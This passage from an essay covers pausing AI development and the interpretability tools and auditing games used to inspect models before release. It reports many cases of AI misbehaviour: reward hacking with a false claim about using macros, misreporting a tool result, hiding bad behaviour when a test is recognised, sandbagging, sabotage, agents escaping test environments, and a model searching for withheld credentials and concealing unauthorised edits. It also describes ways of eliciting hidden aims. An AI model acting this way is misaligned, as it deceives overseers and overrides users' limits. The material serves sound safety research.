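If Olah was right, a company that stops much earlier will find muddled concepts, and one that carries on too long will make its system harder to inspect. But the evidence was thin. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later, objected that nobody could explain how the image programs built their supposedly human-like concepts. When researchers searched widely for the picture that most activated a given neuron, they often got bizarre, unrecognizable images. Filan also pointed out that even clear concepts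 may be hard to find, since neuroscientists struggle to recover people's concepts from the brain's wiring, although people understand one another's concepts easily. Go players had learned a great deal by watching strong programs play, but as far as Filan knew, they had learned nothing new from looking inside the programs.

Later work on language models partly supports Olah. The 30 million patterns that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that large networks contain meaningful concepts. But most single neurons were still hard to interpret, so greater capability had not made such models clear without special tools. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also stopped aiming mainly for a full understanding, which gives little reason to think that models are becoming easy to read. A proper test would apply the same tools to models of increasing capability and compare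 how many of their concepts people can identify, but no such test seems to have settled the question.

The conjecture also assumes that AI will think in human ways before it develops better ones, but it might never think in human ways. Abilities also develop unevenly, so a single model could have familiar concepts for office work and strange ones for mathematics. The conjecture is therefore a good reason to study models at several stages, but a weak reason to wait until human level.

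### The case for stopping sooner

Dickens wants to pause AI as soon as possible, and presents the argument as an addition to AI researcher Katja Grace's short case for doing so. Dickens mostly doubts that anybody would stop at human level, however useful a study might be then.

Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies and their lobbyists would fight a pause much harder than they would today. Some people hope that a careful company will stay ahead of its rivals and use its lead to work on safety at the last minute. Dickens thinks this company would have to choose between a certain loss if it pauses and an uncertain catastrophe if it continues. Its leaders would have a strong incentive to convince themselves that the danger was small. A commenter asked how a stock-market listing would affect the chances of a pause. Anthropic listed its shares four months later, so its leaders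 now also answer to public shareholders.

Dickens also argues that an AI that can speed up safety research can speed up capability research too, and will probably do so more, because AI tends to be best at tasks with easily measured results. Capability gains show up in benchmark scores, but it is often unclear whether a safety idea has worked. Capable AI would also make a pause harder to enforce, because inspectors will struggle to find secret research if one person in a garage can do what once took a team of PhDs. Cheap machines that replace human labour might also change society so much that plans made beforehand no longer work.

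Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in December 2026, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Lifland's group would stop the research itself because postponing a training run does little while research continues. It estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low.

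Lifland's group and Amodei disagree largely about how long it takes to make AI safe. If a year or two of extra work can achieve as much as Amodei hopes, a pause close to the critical point might be long enough. Lifland's group thinks making the danger very small will take many years. On that view, a short pause at human level would not be enough, even with a large windfall.

### Which arguments survive when AI is partly there

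In a footnote, Dickens concedes that by the time governments agree on a pause and work out how to run it, pausing "ASAP" might already mean pausing "at human-level AI". This has partly come true, since AI is now better than skilled people at some tasks and worse at others, so the arguments on both sides look different.

Recent events count against the claim that AI becomes dangerous only after it reaches human level. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked real computer systems in July 2026, even though agents still failed at many ordinary research tasks months later. EconoTimes reports that California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments.

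Dickens's point about money has become stronger and now applies to researchers as well as investors. In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. A pause that took these tools away would upset many of the people whose cooperation it needs.

Secret research is less of a worry for now because it is expensive. EconoTimes puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices. A lone researcher using agents at that rate for 250 days a year would spend $600,000, before paying for the chips to train a large model. If prices fall and agents' judgment improves, secret research will become easier, which is a reason to set up enforcement early.

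It is still uncertain whether AI speeds up capability research more than safety research. METR's estimate covers clearly defined tasks, and the gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. This fits Dickens's argument, but there is no comparable estimate for safety research. OpenAI reported a 77 percent rise in contributions to safety and alignment work between January and September 2026. It linked the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, so the figure mostly reflects where people put their effort. OpenAI also reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. But interpretability research involves a lot of programming and many repeated experiments, which agents should be able to speed up.

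Dickens gives one reason to doubt that stopping sooner would be easier. The public already dislikes AI, and if it starts to take people's jobs, anger could create enough political will to outweigh the money at stake. Dickens hopes this is right, and it may well be, but mass job losses would come only after companies had put human-level AI to work throughout the economy, which is too late to begin studying it before deployment. Angry voters may also ask for job protection rather than careful study of how a model works inside. California's lawsuit suggests that safety incidents can prompt governments to act sooner.

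Bostrom's warning about wasting a pause still applies. A company can reduce this danger by briefly studying every major new model before using it, starting now, and holding a model back longer when it passes one of the tests set in advance. This would give researchers practice, and nobody would have to identify the exact day AI becomes human-level. It would not satisfy Lifland, because work on stronger models would continue between the studies.

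## What researchers would look for inside the system

Researchers studying a new model before deployment need specific questions that they have some chance of answering in the time available and whose answers would affect whether the company deploys it. The four most important are whether the model has aims its developers didn't intend, whether its statements match what it internally represents as true, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, and how it plans.

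### What the study has to find out

Unintended aims are the main worry. Training rewards a model for output that a grader accepts, so a model may learn to please the grader instead of doing the task. Anthropic found a possible case while auditing Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one and added a line at the top of its script declaring that it had used none. It never wrote anything about a grader. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that when the model's activations were translated into text, the text described a grader and described the false line as a way to mislead it.

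When the model gives a wrong answer, researchers would check whether its activations contain the right one. The model may lack the right answer, which more training data might fix. But if its activations contain the right answer, researchers would have reason to distrust everything the model reports, including its claims about its own safety.

Good test results can be meaningless if a model detects that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. According to Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

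Planning matters because serious harm would usually take several steps, and overseers have a better chance of stopping it if they can detect the plan before the model acts. Researchers have seen planning on a very small scale. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model's activations pointed to "rabbit" before it started the second line.

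Amodei compares the obvious shortcut, asking the model, to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but isn't reliable.

So researchers study the activations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of thousands of numbers for every token, called an *activation vector*. A *direction* is a fixed pattern of changes to this list, such as raising the third number a little and lowering the ninetieth a lot. Researchers often find that moving along one direction corresponds to more or less of some concept, and most of the tools below depend on this.

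### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes an activation vector and returns a single score. To build one for false statements, researchers might have a model write a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, and record the activation vector at the end of each. Software then finds a weight for every position in the vector. To judge a new sentence, the probe multiplies each number in the vector by its weight and adds up the results:

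score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the activations, the w's are the fitted weights, and b is a constant that sets the cut-off. A high score means the activations resemble those from the false sentences.

The detector that found the planted fault in the secure-code experiment worked on the same principle. Probes also take very little computation. A probe on a vector of 10,000 numbers needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, while a model with a trillion weights performs about two trillion operations to produce that token. A company could therefore run hundreds of probes on everything the model does.

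Researchers don't always need thousands of examples to find a useful direction in a model's activations. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's team got its best direction for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other, leaving roughly what differs between the two prompts. Anthropic used this direction to change the model's behaviour, but a researcher could also use it as a probe by measuring how far a new activation lies along it. The direction worked better than any the team got from sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate method, which is encouraging for a study with limited time.

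A probe detects only what researchers built it to detect, so a probe for false statements will not detect a plan to copy files. *LatentQA*, which proposes a richer alternative, points out that probes usually return one number or one token and so capture a limited range of behaviour.

The *Jacobian lens* is more open-ended, because researchers don't have to choose beforehand which concepts to look for. They calculate how small changes to the activations at one layer affect the model's later computation, and average the results over many positions in many texts. The average gives them a fixed way to convert activations at that layer into a list of words, so they can read off concepts the model is using partway through a problem. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that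 give noisy readings. In their tests it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) splits an activation vector into a small number of candidate concepts, called *features*. Anthropic used this method to find the 30 million patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet. The features can be subtle. Amodei mentions one for literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating, and another for musical genres that express discontent.

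An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train separately from the model. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, … fₘ, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds them together to produce x̂, an imitation of the original vector. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity, averaged over a huge number of activations, as small as possible:

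loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term, the *reconstruction error*, is the sum of the squared differences between the original activation and the SAE's imitation of it. It is zero only if the SAE reproduces the activation perfectly. Without this term, the SAE could set every feature to zero and explain nothing.

The second term is the *sparsity penalty*. Feature strengths are never negative, so their sum grows as more features switch on or get stronger. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy each activation accurately with an unreadable mixture of thousands of features. The number λ (lambda) sets how large the penalty is for a given sum.

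Suppose one description of an activation uses four features whose strengths add up to 8 and leaves an error of 0.6. Another uses forty features whose strengths add up to 20 and leaves an error of 0.1. If λ, the weight on total strength, is 0.1, the first description has a loss of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and the second a loss of 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.1, so training favours the short description. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.68 and 0.3, and training favours the long one. The right value of λ depends on how much accuracy researchers will give up for a description they can read.

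Designers also have to fix the length of the decoder's directions. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction very long. Some versions replace the penalty with a cap on the number of features that can be active at once.

The features start out unlabelled. To label one, a person looks at the passages that activate it most and guesses what they have in common. Nobody can do this for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses a language model to write the labels, and introduces five new ways to score them. Scoring matters as much as labelling, because a wrong label can mislead everyone who relies on it later.

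In one example, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. An SAE helped explain this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, so the model had apparently worked out its own answer before it called the tool.

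### Circuit tracing

The features alone don't show why Opus 4.6 ignored the tool. It may have relied on its own arithmetic or ignored the tool's output altogether. *Circuit tracing* follows how features affect one another on the way to an answer. For a single prompt and answer, it produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of features with arrows showing their estimated influence.

To make the graph, researchers run the model on the prompt and note which features become active at each token and layer. They then work backwards from the answer, calculating how much a slight change in each earlier feature would raise or lower the model's score for that answer. They repeat this for the features that mattered, discard the weak connections and examine the rest. The calculation gives only an estimate of cause and effect because it relies on very small changes, but researchers can check the estimate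 by actually changing a feature.

In the rigged-tool case, the graph had arrows to the final answer from both the tool's result and the model's earlier calculation, but the "ends in 91" feature outweighed the "ends in 92" feature. So the model had processed the tool's answer and still gave its own. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations into text, they found references to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, not before it. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

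A model might give a false report because it trusts its own arithmetic too much or because it planned to, and the behaviour is the same in both cases. The difference would matter a great deal in a holding period, because a model that is overconfident in its arithmetic needs better training in the use of tools, while a planned false report would be a reason to keep the model contained.

The main drawback of circuit tracing is that each graph covers only one prompt. Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a single model to contain millions. Automation should help, but researchers would still have to choose carefully which cases to study.

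### Steering

Researchers use *steering* to test whether something they have found inside the model affects its behavior. They add a direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, at a chosen strength while the model processes a prompt, then look at what the model does differently.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this formula:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the original activation vector and Δ is the direction. Dividing Δ by its own length and multiplying by the length of h gives it the same length as h. The strength α then sets the size of the push, so at α = 0.5 the push is half as long as h. The push does nothing if α is too small and can produce nonsense if α is too large.

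Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour in tests was a suspicious zero, so Anthropic used steering to check it. When researchers subtracted the direction for test awareness and ran the tests again, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Steering may have had side effects, so the model wouldn't necessarily misbehave that often in ordinary use. Still, steering partly fixed a test that had stopped giving useful information.

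Another experiment changed how Claude Opus 4.6 represented a reward. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Without that line, the model always chose an odd number. With it, the model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. Researchers then built a direction that replaced "rewarded" with "penalised" in the model's representation, and applied it at a single token. The model chose odd numbers much more often, and the change was larger than with a random direction of the same kind. This comparison is important because almost any disturbance might upset a fragile behaviour.

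Steering can also help show whether a model doesn't know an answer or is concealing it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and older model, 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. Harm-detection features were interacting with a refusal feature, which drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 percent.

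The model had evidently kept most of the knowledge it needed, but it is less clear that it was lying. A score of 48.1 percent on two-option questions is close to guessing, whereas a model that deliberately gave only wrong answers would score zero. The model might have lied on half the questions or lost access to the answers on all of them. The study treats this as a case of a model withholding information from someone who may be dangerous, which its developers might even want. Researchers would worry more if they found the same mechanism when the model answered questions about itself.

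### Turning activations into text

The newest tools describe activation vectors in ordinary language. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer questions about activations, such as what role the model under study believes it has been given. This training needs examples with known answers, but researchers don't have them for the questions they care about most.

*Natural language autoencoders*, or NLAs, avoid this by checking descriptions indirectly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the company trains two copies of Claude together. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the same information. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions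 that lead to accurate reconstructions while improving the second copy's rebuilding.

The reconstruction error is the same as in an SAE, but text replaces the list of features. The error doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two copies could in principle learn a code that people can't read. Researchers reduce this risk by first training both copies on readable summaries and by penalising the copy that writes the text for drifting too far from its usual language.

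At the start of training, the reconstructions account for about 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations, and by the end they account for 60 to 80 percent. The rest is missing from the description and may be important.

One well-known safety test checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anyone who had read only the written reasoning would have trusted the result too much.

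NLAs can also help researchers trace a fault to its source. Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one conversation, the NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian after researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect the training data, where they found English translations of foreign prompts paired with untranslated answers. Researchers could have noticed the odd replies without NLAs, but the descriptions suggested where to look for the cause.

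NLA descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then test with slower methods. That order also seems sensible for a holding period, because researchers can read the descriptions quickly and find possibilities nobody had considered, then use steering and circuit tracing to test the ones that matter.

### A full account or a set of checks

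Researchers could use a slowdown to identify the model's parts and explain fully how these produce its behaviour. Alternatively, they could develop checks good enough to support a decision about release.

With a full account, researchers would understand every part of a model, and if none contained a hidden aim, they would have strong grounds for trusting it. Checks are better at showing that a problem is present than that it is absent. A probe that detects a deceptive plan provides useful evidence, but a probe that detects nothing may simply have missed a plan that takes an unfamiliar form. The case for settling for checks therefore depends on how bad a missed problem would be.

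In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which was ambitious but short of a full account of how a model works. He hoped for a more mature tool later, an "MRI for AI" that would work even on very advanced systems. He imagined using it as a doctor uses a scan, to find a problem, treat it, and scan again to see whether the treatment worked. He opposed legally requiring such scans at that stage because nobody knew what a law should require.

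By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Smith and colleagues call their approach "pragmatic interpretability". They choose a problem that matters for making AGI safe, find a version of it they can test on current models, and try the simplest methods first. Their leading example is the Sonnet 4.5 case, in which researchers used one steering direction to fix a serious problem with only a partial understanding of the model.

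The team was disappointed by the results of the more ambitious research. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how well they balanced accuracy against sparsity. In hindsight, it thinks practical tests would have taught it more. For example, it had expected SAE-based probes to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still values SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for, but thinks researchers with a specific question usually do better to collect data about it.

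It also lists technical obstacles to a full account. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Networks can compensate when researchers disable a part, making it harder to tell what that part did. Modern agents also work through long conversations and use tools, so explaining one token explains only a small part of their behavior.

Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues argued that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Both may be right, but a company with a finished model has to decide what to do with it, and it can't schedule a major discovery.

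Anthropic's team reported a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey attributes it mostly to problems with current models. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so people want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning is also becoming less useful as a warning. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team now focuses on detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, though it continues some basic research.

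Some researchers think a full account is closer than that. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, the mixing of unrelated concepts in single neurons. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata found that about 90 percent of neurons had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023, researchers could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons.

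Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with one function that expanded in understandable steps. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If that is typical, researchers could study neurons directly and skip the difficult step of separating their concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

This would be very good news for a study of human-level AI, but it is a working hypothesis, as Cammarata says. The percentages depend on what counts as one job, and a list of jobs does not yet explain how billions of connections produce a decision. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. At least some of it probably does, and a company could find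 out fairly quickly by repeating the audit on its own model.

### How much time each aim needs

Amodei estimated in 2025 that a reliable scan for advanced AI was 5 to 10 years away, and a full account would presumably take at least as long. A company is unlikely to leave a finished model unused for years while its researchers develop the science. If the aim is a full account, it makes more sense to delay building the system, as Amodei proposed, or to fund the research for years beforehand. Cammarata's results could shorten the wait, but nobody should count on that when planning a holding period.

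Researchers would need less time if the 2027 goal is met, because a tool that detects most problems might be ready when the system arrives, and they would need only long enough to use it properly. But with 2027 less than a month away, the people who set that goal are still describing work that they hope will produce results in the next 6 to 18 months, roughly between June 2027 and June 2028. That timetable is for developing methods and doesn't mean that each new model needs 18 months of study.

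Google DeepMind's approach suggests a much faster pace. The team aims to spend no more than two weeks on an open-ended exploration before looking for a practical test of what it has learned. It especially values work that could be useful within two to five years, in case AGI comes soon. A company could run many such explorations at once on a new model and drop the ones that weren't producing useful results.

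A first set of checks can fit into a fairly short study if the tools already exist. Anthropic investigated the language switching and the rigged tool during its audit of Opus 4.6 before release, and it found the macro case in the corresponding audit of Mythos Preview. But some preparation has to wait for the finished model. Its activations won't mean the same things as its predecessor's, so researchers must fit new probes and train a new SAE and a new NLA before relying on them.

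More training improves an NLA, but with diminishing returns. Reconstruction quality rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so if going from 100 to 1,000 steps improves it by a certain amount, getting the same improvement again means training to about 10,000 steps. After a while, researchers would do better to test the hypotheses the tool has produced than to keep training it.

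The standard the company sets will also affect how long it needs. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, suggests that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people muddle through if they also use other safeguards. If all concepts were equally common, that would catch 81 percent of their appearances. This might be good enough for an aim that influences thousands of decisions, since researchers would have many chances to notice it. It would be much less reassuring for a plan that a model represents only once, just before it acts.

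The company also has to allow time for repairs. If the study finds an unintended aim, researchers need to trace its cause, retrain the model and examine it again to check whether training removed the aim or only hid it. Retraining also changes the activations, so they may have to refit some of their tools before the second examination.

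## How reliable the inspection is

If researchers inspect a new model and find nothing wrong, the model may be fine, or they may have missed something. Researchers measure how much inspections miss by running *auditing games*, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Investigators have done very well in some of these games and worse than coin-flipping in others.

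### Four teams and a hidden aim

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They chose a fault that could arise by accident. During training, developers often score a model's answers with a *reward model*, a second AI that stands in for human judges. Reward models have biases, and a model can learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers. Marks and colleagues built a model that exploited these biases as a general aim and wouldn't admit it.

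Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model in the same three stages from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. First they trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places. Then they trained it to prefer answers that exploited most of these biases. The model also began to exploit five biases they had left out of this stage, so it had apparently learned to seek high scores from reward models in general. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim under hostile questioning.

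Three of the four teams in the original game found the model's aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it.

Even prompting could draw out information, though. The model had learned to conceal its aim when it replied as the assistant, so one trick was to have it write the user's next message instead. This revealed something about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples. Another was to have it finish a passage describing the assistant's odd behaviour from the outside, which worked in 11.4 percent. These low rates are still useful because an investigator can easily generate a thousand samples and would expect more than a hundred leaks from the second trick.

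Neither trick worked on the rebuilt model. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One feature became active when the model added a film recommendation, a needless decimal place or a reminder to vote. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text. The researchers who picked it out already knew the answer, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team in a real game.

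The original interpretability audit was easier because its SAE was trained on the invented documents. That seems fair, since a developer has its own training data, but it helps only if some of that data describes the fault.

### AI agents as investigators

AI agents can replay a game afresh each time, whereas people can't once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won the Marks game 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. However, the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

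Anthropic also built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to confirm them by reading many suspicious transcripts.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. The researchers chose 14 faults, including flattery, secret loyalties in world politics and a bias against AI regulation, and planted each one in four ways, making 56 models. Half the models learned their fault from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, and the rest from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, some with a milder method and others with a tougher one.

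The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, since a list of ten mostly wrong suspicions is of little use to a company. The researchers repeated the investigation 16 times for each model and set of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

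| Extra tool | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. The five tools that do need it helped somewhat on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. On those models, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the tougher concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with these five tools than with chat alone.

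SAEs made little difference overall, though they helped the agent find the bias against AI regulation. In one version of the model with that bias, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat and in eight with an SAE, which revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But the agent found it in 14 or 15 runs with each of several other tools.

Part of the problem was the investigating agent, and a better one might get more from the same tools. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests by writing code that produced only the expected answers. The SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty made the investigation worse, because the steered models' answers often contained false confessions, which the agent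 then investigated.

How the models were trained mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the fault in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models. It succeeded in 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the tougher concealment training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in that group. Nobody knows which group a human-level system with a real fault would resemble.

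### Models that do badly on purpose

Developers also need to know whether a model has dangerous abilities, which it could hide by underperforming on tests. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run largely by the UK AI Security Institute. The attacking team prepared five models, two of which scored badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the attackers could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

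The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

The probes did better than reading transcripts, and correctly signalled deception in one model that was deliberately underperforming. But the distracting habits also triggered the probes, and the investigators struggled to tell which signals to trust.

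In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They showed each model a few correct answers to the test questions and checked whether its score jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but some harmless models also improved, and the final tally was still only two out of five.

More usefully, a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. A company may therefore not need to know whether its model is sandbagging to find out how dangerous it could be. It can train the model briefly on every important test and then measure what it can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

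### Testing an audit that a company uses

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs on its models before release. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

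An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models. He judged all five correctly. For each saboteur, he put the chance that it was trying to harm the company above 97 percent and said he would try hard to block its broad deployment.

On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts usually described the sabotage correctly, but the evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and wrote a summary. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, but he missed at least one striking clue. When the researchers gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed", it went on to announce a plan to insert vulnerabilities into Anthropic's code.

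This is reassuring about crude sabotage but gives little evidence about a model that hides its sabotage or behaves well whenever it recognises an audit. Treutlein and colleagues propose testing both next.

### What inspections of real models found

The most detailed record of a real inspection is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using after a 24-hour review. During the review, people from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents, tried to talk the model into stealing its own weights, and ran their automated audit while suppressing internal signs that the model recognized a test. They found no evidence of a coherent harmful aim and recommended going ahead.

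Staff then saw a few dozen serious incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In some cases, it searched the computer's memory for passwords and access keys that its users had withheld. In another case, it edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history.

Anthropic later worked out why the review had missed this. Its automated auditor is poor at simulating the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour appeared. Only a few people could use the model during the review, so it was used for fewer kinds of task than it would be afterwards. The 24-hour limit also encouraged everyone to concentrate on blatant failures.

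Rare behaviour is difficult to catch even with plenty of staff. In its monitoring, Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. At a rate of one in a million, investigators would need to check about three million ordinary transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Anthropic's full assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert time and generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. Investigators can improve their odds by designing situations that tempt the model to misbehave, but they have to guess which situations will tempt it.

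Looking inside the model helped more with explaining the incidents than with predicting them. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during the cover-ups, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. Interpretability tools also found some problems on their own. For example, software that monitored activations during training flagged an episode in which the model searched files for the criteria that would decide its score.

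Anthropic also measured how often the model recognised that it was being tested. A tool that translates activations into text suggested that the model privately considered this in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. Signs of this appeared in only 7 of about 2,700 replies from ordinary coding work at the company. The model could evidently tell the two situations apart some of the time, so its good behaviour in tests needed a further check.

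Researchers made that check by suppressing three directions in the activations, which represented recognising a test, noticing that someone was monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. They also steered with unrelated directions for comparison. Suppressing the three directions made an early version of Mythos Preview behave moderately worse, mainly by making it more willing to help people with harmful requests. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The altered model still misbehaved less than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6.

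In a similar experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour had risen from zero to about 8 percent. The result for Mythos Preview is more comforting, but some of the model's recognition of tests may have survived. Researchers suppressed it about as strongly as they could without making the model's output strange.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition that appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32, 35 and 36 percent for three earlier models. The 29 percent reported for Mythos Preview is based on a looser measure. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. That is a serious omission, because the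 43 percent could be harmless or very worrying, depending on whether the model would make the same choices without recognising the test.

Anthropic has also become less confident overall. By September 2026, when it introduced Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low. Anthropic said it changed the rating because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests; its own inspections had not prompted the change.

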